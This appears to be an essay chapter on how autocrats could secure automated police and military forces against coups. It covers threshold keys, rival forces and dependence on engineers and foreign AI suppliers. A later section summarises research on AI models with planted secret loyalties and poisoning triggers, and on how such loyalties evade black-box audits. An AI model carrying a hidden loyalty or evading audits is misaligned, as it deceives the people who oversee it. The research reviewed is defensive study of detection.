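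Under the two-person rule, each crew of the land-based missile force has two officers, so that a rogue officer cannot launch alone. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of any two crews are enough to launch them. This low threshold keeps a few refusals from blocking a valid order, since four crews would have to refuse to prevent a launch.

The US president is not bound by a two-person rule, although Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, a comparison of how nuclear states share launch authority, notes that such a rule is standard in every other part of nuclear weapons work. The only check on a president's launch order is that officers might hesitate to carry it out. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that someone who received an unexplained order should ask the president for more information rather than refuse it.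 If software replaced these officers, this check would be lost unless their hesitation were written into the software as a rule.

Much of this applies to automated forces at home. A ruler can separate possession of a robot from authority over it, require two people for dangerous orders, and set how many refusals will block such an order. But police robots and patrol drones, unlike missiles, act all day. A ruler can't approve every arrest, so he has to hand out working keys in advance.

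*War on the Rocks* argues that no command system can combine the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons. A police force needs that flexibility every day. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes a similar pressure in cyber defence, where attacks may come so fast that leaders have to authorise a response before they know when or how their forces will use it. Each key a ruler delegates this way controls only part of his forces, but that may still be enough for a coup. Davidson argued that a tenth of the systems could win if the rest stayed idle.

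The consequences of error also differ. A mistaken nuclear launch would be so terrible that a government may accept some risk of being unable to fire. According to Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, Chinese leaders put strict control of their missiles ahead of the missiles' survival whenever they had to choose. They could do this because they planned to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. A ruler facing a coup may have only a few hours to respond, and he can recall a drone, unlike a missile. He therefore has reason to care more about "always" and less about "never", and so to issue more keys to more people.

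### Keys that several people share

Some systems require several people to agree before a key works. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir instead uses a curve to encode the secret. In his *k*-of-*n* threshold scheme, *n* people each hold a share of the secret, any *k* of them can recover it, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

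Suppose the secret is 6 and the scheme is 3-of-5. Whoever sets it up, known as the dealer, picks two random numbers, say 4 and 3, and forms the curve

*q*(*x*) = 6 + 4*x* + 3*x*².

Holder 1 receives the remainder when *q*(1) is divided by 17, holder 2 receives the remainder for *q*(2), and so on. The five shares are 13, 9, 11, 2 and 16. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can calculate the secret, *q*(0). The first three compute 3 × 13 − 3 × 9 + 11 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 17, so the secret is 6. The first two alone can work out only that the secret is the remainder when 12 plus the third share is divided by 17. Each possible third share gives a different secret, so they know no more about the secret than an outsider. Real systems work the same way with far larger numbers.

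Such schemes are in everyday use. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of the internet's naming system, where any five of seven key holders can reconstruct the master key after a disaster. Shamir's method also suits an organisation whose members come and go. The dealer can draw a new curve through the same secret and issue new shares, which makes a dismissed official's old share useless. Some holders can also be given more shares than others. In one of Shamir's examples, a company president has three shares and can sign alone, while three ordinary executives have to sign together.

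However, the dealer knows the whole secret at the start. Another textbook, *Cryptography*, describes how the holders may later give their shares to a trusted authority that reconstructs the secret for them. Either the dealer or the authority could therefore end up with a complete key. A state can avoid this by giving each official a separate key and programming the machines to require valid signatures from three out of five officials. The list of five names is then stored in the software, and anyone who can update the software can change the list.

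A faction can command the forces with *k* keys and block them with *n* − *k* + 1, which leaves only *k* − 1 for everyone else. The table compares three schemes on the assumption that each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of giving a faction the use of his key and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being unavailable or refusing when the state needs him. In the two shared schemes, the ruler holds one of the five keys.

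| | 1-of-1 | 3-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys needed to command | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Keys needed to block | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of capture | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Chance of paralysis | 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| Colleagues needed to block the ruler | Not possible | 3 | 1 |
| Colleagues needed to use force without him | Not possible | 3 | Not possible |

On these assumptions, requiring three of five keys protects well against both dangers. Requiring all five makes capture almost impossible, but the system fails two times in five. Shamir warned that a group may be unable to act when every member has a veto.

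The weak point is the assumption that key holders decide independently, because members of an elite watch each other before choosing a side. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis in which each holder has a 60 percent chance of joining the plotters, and that nobody joins at any other time. Each holder's overall chance of joining is then 3 percent. If the holders decided independently, a 3-of-5 scheme would fall to the plotters about once in 4,000 cases. Because the same crisis affects them all, the chance is instead 3.4 percent, slightly worse than if one of them held the only key. Splitting a key protects well against theft, accidents and isolated traitors, but poorly against a shift of opinion across the whole elite.

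### Why a frightened ruler wants a single key

In a 3-of-5 scheme, where any three of five keyholders can command the forces, a ruler who wants to arrest a colleague needs two others to agree, and they may expect to be next. Three colleagues could also turn the forces on him without his key. Holding the only key removes both problems, so a ruler who fears the people around him will prefer it, even though a plotter would then need only that key.

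Nuclear command in party states has also become concentrated in one leader. Wellerstein reports that China is believed to require the heads of two committees to authorise a nuclear strike, but the same man heads both, so he can give both authorisations. The Washington Times (2024) describes a study by a US Air Force think tank, which concluded that only the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch and that Xi, as its chairman, has the final say. Both accounts leave the decision to Xi, though they differ on the formal rule.

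North Korea, formally a party state but ruled by one family, has a constitution that puts one person in command of its nuclear forces. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), Article 89 gives Kim Jong Un this command as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and probably just makes an existing arrangement public. The assembly still elects the chairman but can no longer remove him, while he can dismiss the assembly's president and its deputies. Outsiders first saw the text through the South Korean government. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reports that Pyongyang published it online in November.

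A single key works well for the ruler while he is healthy, free and in contact with his forces. Shamir called this arrangement the most secure but "highly unreliable", because sudden death or sabotage can make the secret inaccessible.

If plotters isolate the ruler, the outcome depends on what the machines do when no valid order arrives. If the machines stop, a few hundred armed men may be enough to take the capital. If they continue with their last orders, the machines guarding him stay at their posts, but nobody can redirect them.

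A state can also program an automatic response. From 1957 to 1968, as Knight-Boyle recounts, standing American orders called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, all of President Johnson's advisers at a meeting on the subject recommended major changes, and he removed the presumption of an all-out response. North Korea's nuclear law has a similar clause. It requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if hostile attacks endanger the command system, according to The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*. Under a domestic version, machines might seal off the capital and detain certain officials if the ruler was silent for six hours. Such a rule could deter plotters, but a broken cable or a long surgery could also set it off.

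The other way to prepare for the ruler's absence is to delegate authority. In 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Two years later Kennedy's national security adviser warned that a subordinate facing Russian forces could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely. Better warning and communications helped Washington gradually withdraw the delegated powers.

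North Korea may be moving in the opposite direction, because Article 89 also lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that Pyongyang saw a danger in leaving launch authority with one man, since a single precise strike could kill him. It adds that nobody knows whether Kim would delegate in practice.

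Delegating command is riskier when the threat is a coup than when it is a foreign attack. A deputy who gains command when the ruler stops responding has a reason to silence him, and is probably close enough to do it.

Coercion is harder to guard against, since a signature shows that someone used the key but not whether he was forced to. Engineers can give the ruler a second code to use under duress, which appears to work but freezes the forces. That would defeat plotters who need his machines, but it would help those who already have soldiers loyal to them and only need the machines not to intervene.

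Signatures make it harder to impersonate a ruler, but only while he controls the key. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes, and the FBI later recovered his nuclear code card from a hospital bin. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months. Doctors, bodyguards and aides will also be near a ruler's key at times, and a thief could do far more with it than with Reagan's card if machines carried out signed orders without a command centre in between.

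The same people matter if the leader has a stroke. The forces then have no commander unless someone keeps a spare key, and whoever keeps it may decide who rules next. This is the guardianship dilemma again, except that the leader depends on one official with a key instead of a palace guard.

### Shared keys as protection for the party

These problems suggest using the technology differently, with the party's leading body holding the keys so that neither the ruler nor a faction can use the machines alone. Shamir wrote that threshold schemes suit cases where "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests must cooperate", which describes a Politburo fairly well. There is a precedent in the Soviet Politburo, which Wellerstein notes could apparently act collectively to give a military authority command of nuclear weapons.

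Such a system could apply different rules to different orders. The ruler might direct border defence with only his own key, while any armed action against senior officials or party buildings would need four of seven Politburo keys. Changing the software or the list of key holders might need five. A vote to dismiss the ruler would also have to cancel his key automatically, because otherwise a leader in Khrushchev's position could lose the vote and still command the army.

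The officials could hold the ruler to a promise not to purge them, since he could not send machines to arrest them without the consent of several colleagues. The ruler would also benefit, because kidnapping him would no longer be enough to take control of the state. A compromise that gives him a veto is to require his key plus any two of four others. On the table's assumptions, this cuts the chance of capture to about 0.5 percent, but the chance of paralysis stays at about 10 percent because the system still stops whenever he is unavailable.

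Shared keys restrain a ruler only if he cannot choose who holds them. Israel is believed to require both the prime minister and the defence minister to approve a nuclear strike, and when one person holds both posts, another minister gives the second approval. China has no such safeguard against Xi holding both posts. A ruler who appoints the other key holders could choose people who depend on him, or leave the positions empty and claim an emergency.

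Emergency rules pose a similar problem. One American proposal that Wellerstein describes would require the president to get the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, but would let him act alone if he could not reach them. In a struggle within the elite, a ruler could exploit this exception by making his colleagues unreachable. Without an exception, plotters could paralyse the state by detaining enough of them. Under the present Russian system, any two of the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff can probably authorise a nuclear strike. The same rule would not have protected Gorbachev in August 1991, when the plotters included his defence minister and had taken his nuclear briefcase.

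A party could therefore make itself safer from both a ruler and a small faction, but only if its leaders can impose the rules and then keep control of the software that enforces them. Their best chance probably comes just after a ruler dies or falls, when no successor is yet strong enough to refuse. Brezhnev's colleagues had this leverage over him in 1964, after Khrushchev fell. But the leaders most eager to automate their forces may be those whose colleagues already have no leverage over them.

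## Rival forces that share the same software

A ruler who will not share his key can still use counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed services independent so that each can stop the others. The army, the presidential guard and the armed police each have their own commander, weapons and line to the ruler, so plotters in one service have to win over or neutralise the rest.

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria used rival forces to prevent coups. A guard force needs enough troops near the capital to fight any disloyal units that get there, weapons comparable to the army's, and orders that bypass the defence ministry. It doesn't need to be able to beat the army in a civil war. Saudi Arabia, for example, placed National Guard garrisons between the capital and the regular army's bases near the borders. In Iraq, the ruling party's only security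 chief nearly overthrew the government in June 1973, and the regime then set up several agencies with overlapping duties. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in November 1970, was still president in 1999.

Training the army's officers well can also help the ruler. An officer who knows how to plan an operation will want to outnumber the guard before attempting a coup, so he has to recruit more units and send more messages, which makes the plot easier to discover.

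Quinlivan's cases show that one guard can create the need for another. Iraq's Republican Guard had about one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980 and later grew to 28, too many to staff from Saddam Hussein's inner circle. After the Gulf War, the regime formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect itself from the ordinary one. Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his cases cannot show how often counterbalancing fails.

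### Party control inside the army

Communist parties also place political commissars in the army, party officials who serve alongside military commanders and report to the party. At times, Soviet commissars had to countersign their commanders' orders. The security service runs its own informers in the same units, and party committees decide promotions. A colonel who wants to march his regiment on the capital therefore has to deceive or recruit people in his own headquarters before he approaches another unit.

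The best evidence that this works comes from states that copied it. In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), Adam Casey examined all the autocracies that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk that a regime would collapse, while American, French and British sponsorship had no clear link with survival. Casey argues that this is because Moscow imposed effective measures against coups and the Western powers did not. He said in a 2024 interview with Democracy Paradox, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*, that no Soviet-backed regime ever fell to its own military.

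The United States tried to build professional armies that stayed out of politics, but in a weak dictatorship such an army could become a rival to the ruler. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, responded by building up a paramilitary force and several intelligence agencies. In November 1960, American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him, but his civil guard held them off until loyal troops arrived. He then purged more officers, and three years later an American-backed coup removed him.

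But Soviet clients had other advantages. Soviet troops were stationed in several Eastern European states, and Cuban troops defeated the 1977 coup attempt in Angola. Some clients had also come to power through revolutions that destroyed the old army. These advantages make it hard to tell how much commissars and party control of promotions contributed to the clients' survival. These controls also weakened the clients' armies, and Casey notes that Moscow struggled to build effective ones in Afghanistan and Ethiopia.

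Party controls protect the leadership from the army better than they protect leaders from each other, because a commissar won't stop a plot that includes the person he reports to. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry all joined the same plot.

### Evidence on counterbalancing

Counterbalancing seems to make coup attempts fail more often without making them rarer. De Bruin reached this conclusion in *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018), using data on security forces and sixteen case studies. Her later book covers 110 countries over fifty years and draws on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Creating a new force increases the odds of a coup attempt in the following year, apparently because the army resents the competition.

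De Bruin attributes the failures to the other forces' incentive to resist, since the army may disband them or reduce their status if it takes power. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that in her case studies, twelve of the sixteen coup attempts failed, and the threat of resistance mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating several forces.

The type of force may also matter. In De Bruin's data, coup attempts are more likely after a ruler creates a new militia or intelligence service, but presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. Cuba, which strengthened its police after the revolution, is one of her successful cases. But rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create a new force, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule out this explanation.

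Other studies reach different results. Jin (2024) reports in the review *Coup-proofing* that Jonathan Powell found no link between the number of ground forces and either coup attempts or their success, although paramilitary forces reduced both. Sudduth (2016) reports in *Coup-proofing and civil war* that another study found that attempts first fall and then rise as counterbalancing increases, with no effect on success. De Bruin's measure seems better suited to the question because it records who commands each force and where it is deployed. Still, the protection counterbalancing offers is less certain than its popularity among rulers suggests.

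Her explanation also matters for automation, because a machine has no career to lose under a new government. An automated guard will resist a coup only if its designers gave it a rule to do so, and that rule has to distinguish a coup from a military exercise or a lawful change of leader. The guard's human commander still has a job to protect, so the career incentive works as long as he controls the machines.

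Automation could also make a failed coup bloodier. De Bruin finds that coup attempts are more likely to escalate into civil war when an armed counterweight exists. In the Dominican Republic, for example, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but one in 1965 led to civil war. Human officers usually try to avoid such fights, but two automated forces would follow their orders to resist each other.

### What a shared component does

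Three forces can have separate commanders, barracks and keys and still depend on the same software. A shared component is a model, data centre, network or update service on which several forces depend. Suppose a faction has a 20 percent chance of capturing each of three forces, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it captures all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

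Now suppose that all three use a component that the faction has a 5 percent chance of capturing, and that whoever controls it controls every force. If the faction fails to capture it, the faction can still try to take the forces one by one. The total chance becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or about 5.8 percent.

The shared component is much harder to capture than any one force, yet sharing it makes a complete takeover seven times as likely. Sharing also reduces the value of adding more forces, as the table shows.

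| Number of forces | No shared component | Component captured with chance 1% | Component captured with chance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 5.2% |

Adding a fourth force cuts the total risk to one-fifth of its previous level if the forces' systems are fully separate, but hardly reduces it if they share the component with a 5 percent risk of compromise. Guarding each force better also helps little. Cutting the chance of capturing each one from 20 to 10 percent lowers the total only to 5.1 percent. Halving the component's risk instead lowers it to 3.3 percent.

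The 0.8 percent figure is too low for human forces because their commanders can share a grievance. In 1991, the three Soviet service chiefs all opposed the same treaty. The only remaining independence came from subordinates who refused orders, and automation would have removed it.

How much a faction gains also depends on which component it captures. Control of the update service could give it command of every machine, while control of the network would only let it cut forces off from their commanders. Control of a data centre falls between the two, because its operators could stop any machine that relies on it and might be able to replace the model that runs there.

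A model with a secret loyalty would be harder to notice than any of these. Forethought points out that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. If those systems also helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so replacing an old model might not remove it.

A component that can only stop machines is less dangerous, but still useful to plotters. Suppose the faction needs to capture at least one force and can use the component to disable the others. The chance of capturing at least one of three forces is about 49 percent. Its chance of winning is then 0.05 × 0.49 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 3.2 percent, which is still four times the figure for separate systems.

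### The price of keeping systems apart

Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent providers. An autocrat could go further and give each force its own model, data centre and update service, with no staff in common.

This would reduce his military power. If he divides enough chips to train one leading model equally among three projects, all three models may be worse than a foreign rival's. Good engineers are also scarce, and three teams would have to find and repair faults that one team could have fixed once. Rulers who counterbalance already face a similar tradeoff. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that the practice weakens armies by diverting resources from them. According to Quinlivan, Syria gave new T-72 tanks to the guard units around Damascus and older ones to units facing Israel.

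Separation also makes it harder for the forces to fight together. Sudduth describes a study of battles between 1965 and 1999 in which attackers who did more coup-proofing than their opponents lost more soldiers for each enemy soldier they killed. One reason is that rulers stop units from training or communicating with each other. This may hurt automated forces more, because drones, air defences and ground robots need to exchange data within seconds. The ruler could let the forces exchange messages in a common format while keeping their models and updates separate. That would preserve some cooperation, but a flaw in the software that reads the messages would affect every force.

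Separate systems may each be easier to capture, since each has fewer people defending it. In the example, three independent systems are safer than three that share the component as long as the chance of capturing each one stays below about 39 percent, which leaves considerable room for weaker security. But the chance that a faction captures at least one of them rises, and one may be enough for a coup if the others do nothing.

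A ruler who separates just one force gets about four-fifths of the risk reduction he would get from separating all three. If two forces share the 5 percent component and the third is independent, the chance that all three fall is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04) × 0.2, or about 1.8 percent. The independent force does not need the best model, since its main task is to hold a few buildings for a few days. It could even be soldiers with rifles and ordinary radios. The ruler would then depend heavily on that force's commander, a smaller version of the guardianship dilemma.

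Two forces with different suppliers are still not fully separate if those suppliers rent the same data centre, use the same foreign chips or send the same engineer to install updates.

### Whether separate models fail alike

Models from different developers can share weaknesses without sharing any equipment, because their developers use similar methods and train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they had different developers and designs.

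Attackers can also tamper with training data deliberately. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden trigger. That was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on far more text. The trigger only made the models produce nonsense, and they were much smaller than today's leading systems. But nonsense might be enough for a faction that wanted rival forces to stay idle, and documents planted on the public internet could enter several developers' training data at once.

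Other results give more reason to keep models separate. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a model on number sequences written by another model that preferred owls. The trained model came to prefer owls too, but only when both had started from the same base model. A hidden loyalty that spread this way would probably stay within one family of models. Models also differed widely in how many false alarms they raised in the insider-threat test described earlier.

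None of these experiments measured whether someone could take over several military systems in the same way, and giving the same wrong answer to an exam question is very different from accepting the same forged order. But the results do suggest that a ruler should not assume the forces would be captured independently just because each has its own model. If an attack has a 0.2 chance of working on one force's model, and an attack that works there works on each of the others half the time, the chance that all three forces are captured is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent. That is almost as high as with the shared component. Ordinary software that checks signatures and limits where a machine can go would help, because a trick that fools a model might not fool that software.

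### When a faction could seize everything at once

A faction could realistically seize control of all the rival forces at once if machines did most of the fighting near the capital, they all took updates or orders from one place, and nobody could disconnect them in time. The tools that China's army is known to be testing mostly advise commanders, so a faction that captured those tools would still need soldiers.

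Where automation has gone further, an independent force near the capital would be the main obstacle to a complete takeover, provided its machines still act when plotters cut the ruler's communications. The ruler can order them in advance to defend certain buildings if they lose contact, which is safer than ordering them to attack any force that moves.

A standoff in Damascus in 1984 shows how a ruler can use separate forces to counter a rival. Hafez al-Asad had fallen ill and suspected that his brother Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, whose four brigades were the largest force in the city. Asad brought in the special forces and part of an armoured division to support the Republican Guard, and the two sides confronted each other for about a month. During that time, Quinlivan writes, the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave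 the Defense Companies. The brothers then met, and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority.

Separate automated forces could also have produced a standoff and given the brothers time to bargain. But no sheikh could have persuaded Rifaat's machines to leave. Each brother would also have had a reason to attack early, in case the other broke into his software first.

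## Dependence on engineers and vendors

A ruler who splits keys and separates forces still needs people who can write, install and repair the software. Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue in *The AI Autocrat* that these people could become a new threat to him.

AI can take over much of the work of censors, clerks and intelligence analysts, but a small staff of engineers and data scientists still has to build, maintain and retrain it. A ruler can spot a lazy censor by reading the newspaper, but he cannot tell from code whether an engineer has repaired a fault or planted one. According to Gunitsky, engineers can therefore influence which threats the system flags, which posts it suppresses and whom the police arrest without the leadership noticing.

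### The comparison with Rome's Praetorian Guard

Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which began as the Roman emperors' bodyguard. In AD 193 the guard killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. Gunitsky draws a different lesson from AD 68, when the guard brought down Nero just by deserting him for a rival. Engineers could likewise desert a ruler by letting his systems fail at a critical moment.

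Engineers are a poor match for the Praetorian Guard in one respect, which is that they are unarmed. *Could Putin's Praetorian Guard Play the Same Trick on Its Creator* (Goble 2018) reports an earlier comparison by the Russian commentator Alfred Kokh, who likened Putin's National Guard to the Praetorians. Kokh stresses that the emperors gave the Praetorians a special position as an armed force in the capital. Such a guard can kill a ruler and proclaim a new one the same day, while engineers who disable a ruler's systems need someone else to seize the palace.

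Engineers are harder to replace than the Praetorian Guard was. In 193, a few months after the guard auctioned off the throne, the general Septimius Severus marched on Rome, dismissed the whole guard and filled its ranks from his own legions. A ruler who dismissed all his engineers would have no such reserve. He also might not know that he should dismiss them, because an engineer's defection can look like an ordinary technical failure, whereas everyone in Rome could see when the guard had changed sides.

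### Russia's measures for technology workers

The main evidence that rulers already feel this dependence comes from Russia. IT specialists began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Gunitsky notes that the Kremlin responded with favours instead of threats. It let technology workers defer conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months after the invasion, IT workers received waivers. Gunitsky argues that a regime needs only a few engineers to run an AI system, but has to keep all of them because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need and cannot train replacements quickly.

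The official measures match this description but are also consistent with other motives. Putin's decree of 2 March 2022 cut profit tax for accredited IT companies to zero until the end of 2024 and let their employees defer conscription until they turned 27. Its stated purpose was to speed up the industry's growth. SAP, Oracle and Microsoft suspended sales in Russia that week, so Russian banks and factories suddenly needed programmers too. The defence ministry's exemptions from mobilisation that September also covered staff of banks, telecoms operators and major news outlets, who would not count as digital praetorians.

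The Russian case is therefore good evidence that engineers are hard to replace and that a ruler will pay to keep them, but it does little to show that they have power over him. Most of the specialists who disliked the war left, and those who stayed got cheaper mortgages but no say in policy.

### Secret loyalties

An engineer usually needs access to a system at the time he sabotages it, but a secret loyalty built into an AI model could keep working after he has retired. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, names hostile states, executives at AI companies and other powerful people as actors that such a model might serve.

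Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most dangerous group, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. The head of a project can order a change, decide who checks it and explain away what they find, while a junior engineer has to get it past colleagues. In a party state, the project's leader could be the minister in charge of a programme or the founder of the company that supplies it.

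Such a bias can arise without a plot. The position paper mentions a model in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users caught it searching for Musk's opinions because the searches were visible. A deliberately hidden loyalty would be harder to find, since the model can behave normally in nearly every situation and a tester does not know whom it favours or what would reveal it.

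Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how hard it is to detect a model's secret loyalty by questioning it. They built three small models that behaved like ordinary assistants except in narrow circumstances, where they favoured one politician about 70 percent of the time. They questioned each model in five ways, with 30 attempts for each. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they also knew the circumstances that brought it out. Once they knew the politician's name, between 3 and 6 percent of attempts on each model succeeded.

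Even that low rate should worry a plotter. If 5 percent of attempts succeed, 60 attempts have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and a ruler can have software try the name of every Politburo member and senior general. But Lamerton and Roger also built three models in which the tampered examples made up a smaller share of the training data, and with those models, auditors who knew the name had at most one success in 150 attempts.

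Testing a model for loyalty to a named suspect can also produce false positives. When an automated auditor was given both the politician's name and the circumstances, the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of its audits, even though no one had tampered with it. A ruler who suspects his defence minister could mistake such answers for evidence against him.

Inspecting the training data was a better way to detect tampering than questioning the finished model. A second AI picked out tampered examples even when they were a small fraction of the total, though less precisely as the fraction shrank. A state can run this check on models it trains itself, but usually not on models it rents, because the supplier keeps the data.

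These were small models with narrow loyalties, and the auditors could not look inside them. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. No model disclosed its hidden behaviour when asked directly. An AI investigator's success rate in exposing the behaviours depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, and stronger training against exposure made the audits harder. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still lists as open questions whether examining a model's internals can reveal a secret loyalty and whether anyone can then remove it.

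Who orders an audit matters as much as how well it is done. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that the executive branch has good reason to test models for loyalty to a vendor or a foreign state, but not for hidden loyalty to itself. A party ruler's auditors would likewise look for loyalty to his rivals rather than to him. If the Politburo installed machines that needed keys from four of its members, only the members other than the ruler would want to know whether the machines secretly obeyed him alone.

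### Foreign and private suppliers

Many of the engineers a ruler depends on do not work for him. Even in China, Gunitsky notes, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models, rather than party or state agencies. Most other autocracies cannot build such models and will have to rent them. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, OpenAI and Oracle, American companies subject to American law, will operate the giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi.

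On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, or 1:21 a.m. in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers, although its older ones stayed available. On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, DW reported.

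Foreign governments had little reason to expect this. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order treated such access as an export and applied to foreigners from every country.

Washington acted because it feared that hackers could misuse the models, and no ruler is known to have lost a security system as a result. But the interruption lasted 19 days, much longer than the Soviet coup of August 1991, which was over in less than three. The exemption for trusted partners also matters, because a government that can restore access to some users and not others could decide whether the ruler or the faction gets it during a coup in a client state.

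Surveillance companies have failed or dropped their clients before. In July 2015 intruders broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker, and published its emails, code and client list. The company then asked its customers to stop using its software. NSO, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, ended its contract with the United Arab Emirates after someone used Pegasus on the phone of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler. An English court found that the ruler's agents were responsible. Another Israeli company, Cellebrite, announced in 2021 that it would stop selling its phone-unlocking equipment to Russia, but Russian investigators kept using the devices they already had.

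A breach might hurt a ruler more than losing access to the system would, because intruders could publish the list of officials he suspects and so provoke them into a preemptive coup.

The Cellebrite case also shows that a ruler's exposure depends on where the system runs. He could buy a service from a foreign company or run a foreign model on his own servers.

| Arrangement | Who could switch it off | Who could tamper with it |
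|---|---|---|
| Domestic model, domestic staff | The engineers and their minister | The engineers and their minister |
| Service run by a foreign company | The company or its government | The company, or its government through it |
| Foreign model on domestic servers | The local operators | The developer before delivery, local engineers afterwards |

Smaller party states such as Laos or Cuba could download a published Chinese model and run it themselves. Nobody in Beijing could then turn it off, but these states would again need their own engineers.

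### Foreign suppliers as protection against coups

Dependence on foreigners can protect a ruler from his own elite. Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest coup-proofing device. Byzantine emperors recruited their Varangian Guard largely from Scandinavia. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, for a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts.

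Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator's legionnaires*, tested whether recruiting foreigners into the armed forces protects autocracies from coups, using data from 1946 to 2010. Coup attempts occurred in 6.2 percent of country-years. The predicted chance of an attempt was 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points lower in states that recruited foreigners, and the attempts that did occur there succeeded less often. Some additional tests were not statistically significant by the usual standard, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

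One argument is that foreign soldiers owe their jobs to the ruler, have few friends in the local elite and could not govern if they won. The main example is Uganda in 1974, when rebel officers captured the capital, Kampala. Units under Zairian and Sudanese commanders refused to join them and were crucial in saving Idi Amin.

A foreign AI company is unlikely to start a coup, but it is equally unlikely to resist one. Like foreign soldiers who guard a ruler, it has no local base. A general who wanted its help would have to persuade executives abroad, which is much riskier than approaching a colleague in private, and the company could hardly rule the country itself. But foreign soldiers defend a ruler largely because his successor would probably get rid of them. OpenAI and Oracle would lose much less, since they have other customers and could sell the same service to whoever won.

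A foreign supplier's government might care more than the supplier does about who rules the client country, as Washington did about President Diem in South Vietnam. Renting a security system from abroad therefore makes a ruler safer from his generals only as long as that government wants him to stay in power.

### Why engineers may be a weak threat

Engineers command no troops, so Lian's last-mile problem affects them too. As long as people make the arrests, an engineer who hides a plot from the ruler still needs their support. Engineers also have no clear record of leading coups. For a century, telephone engineers, radio operators and cipher clerks have been able to cut off a ruler's communications or read his messages, but officers and politicians have led the coups.

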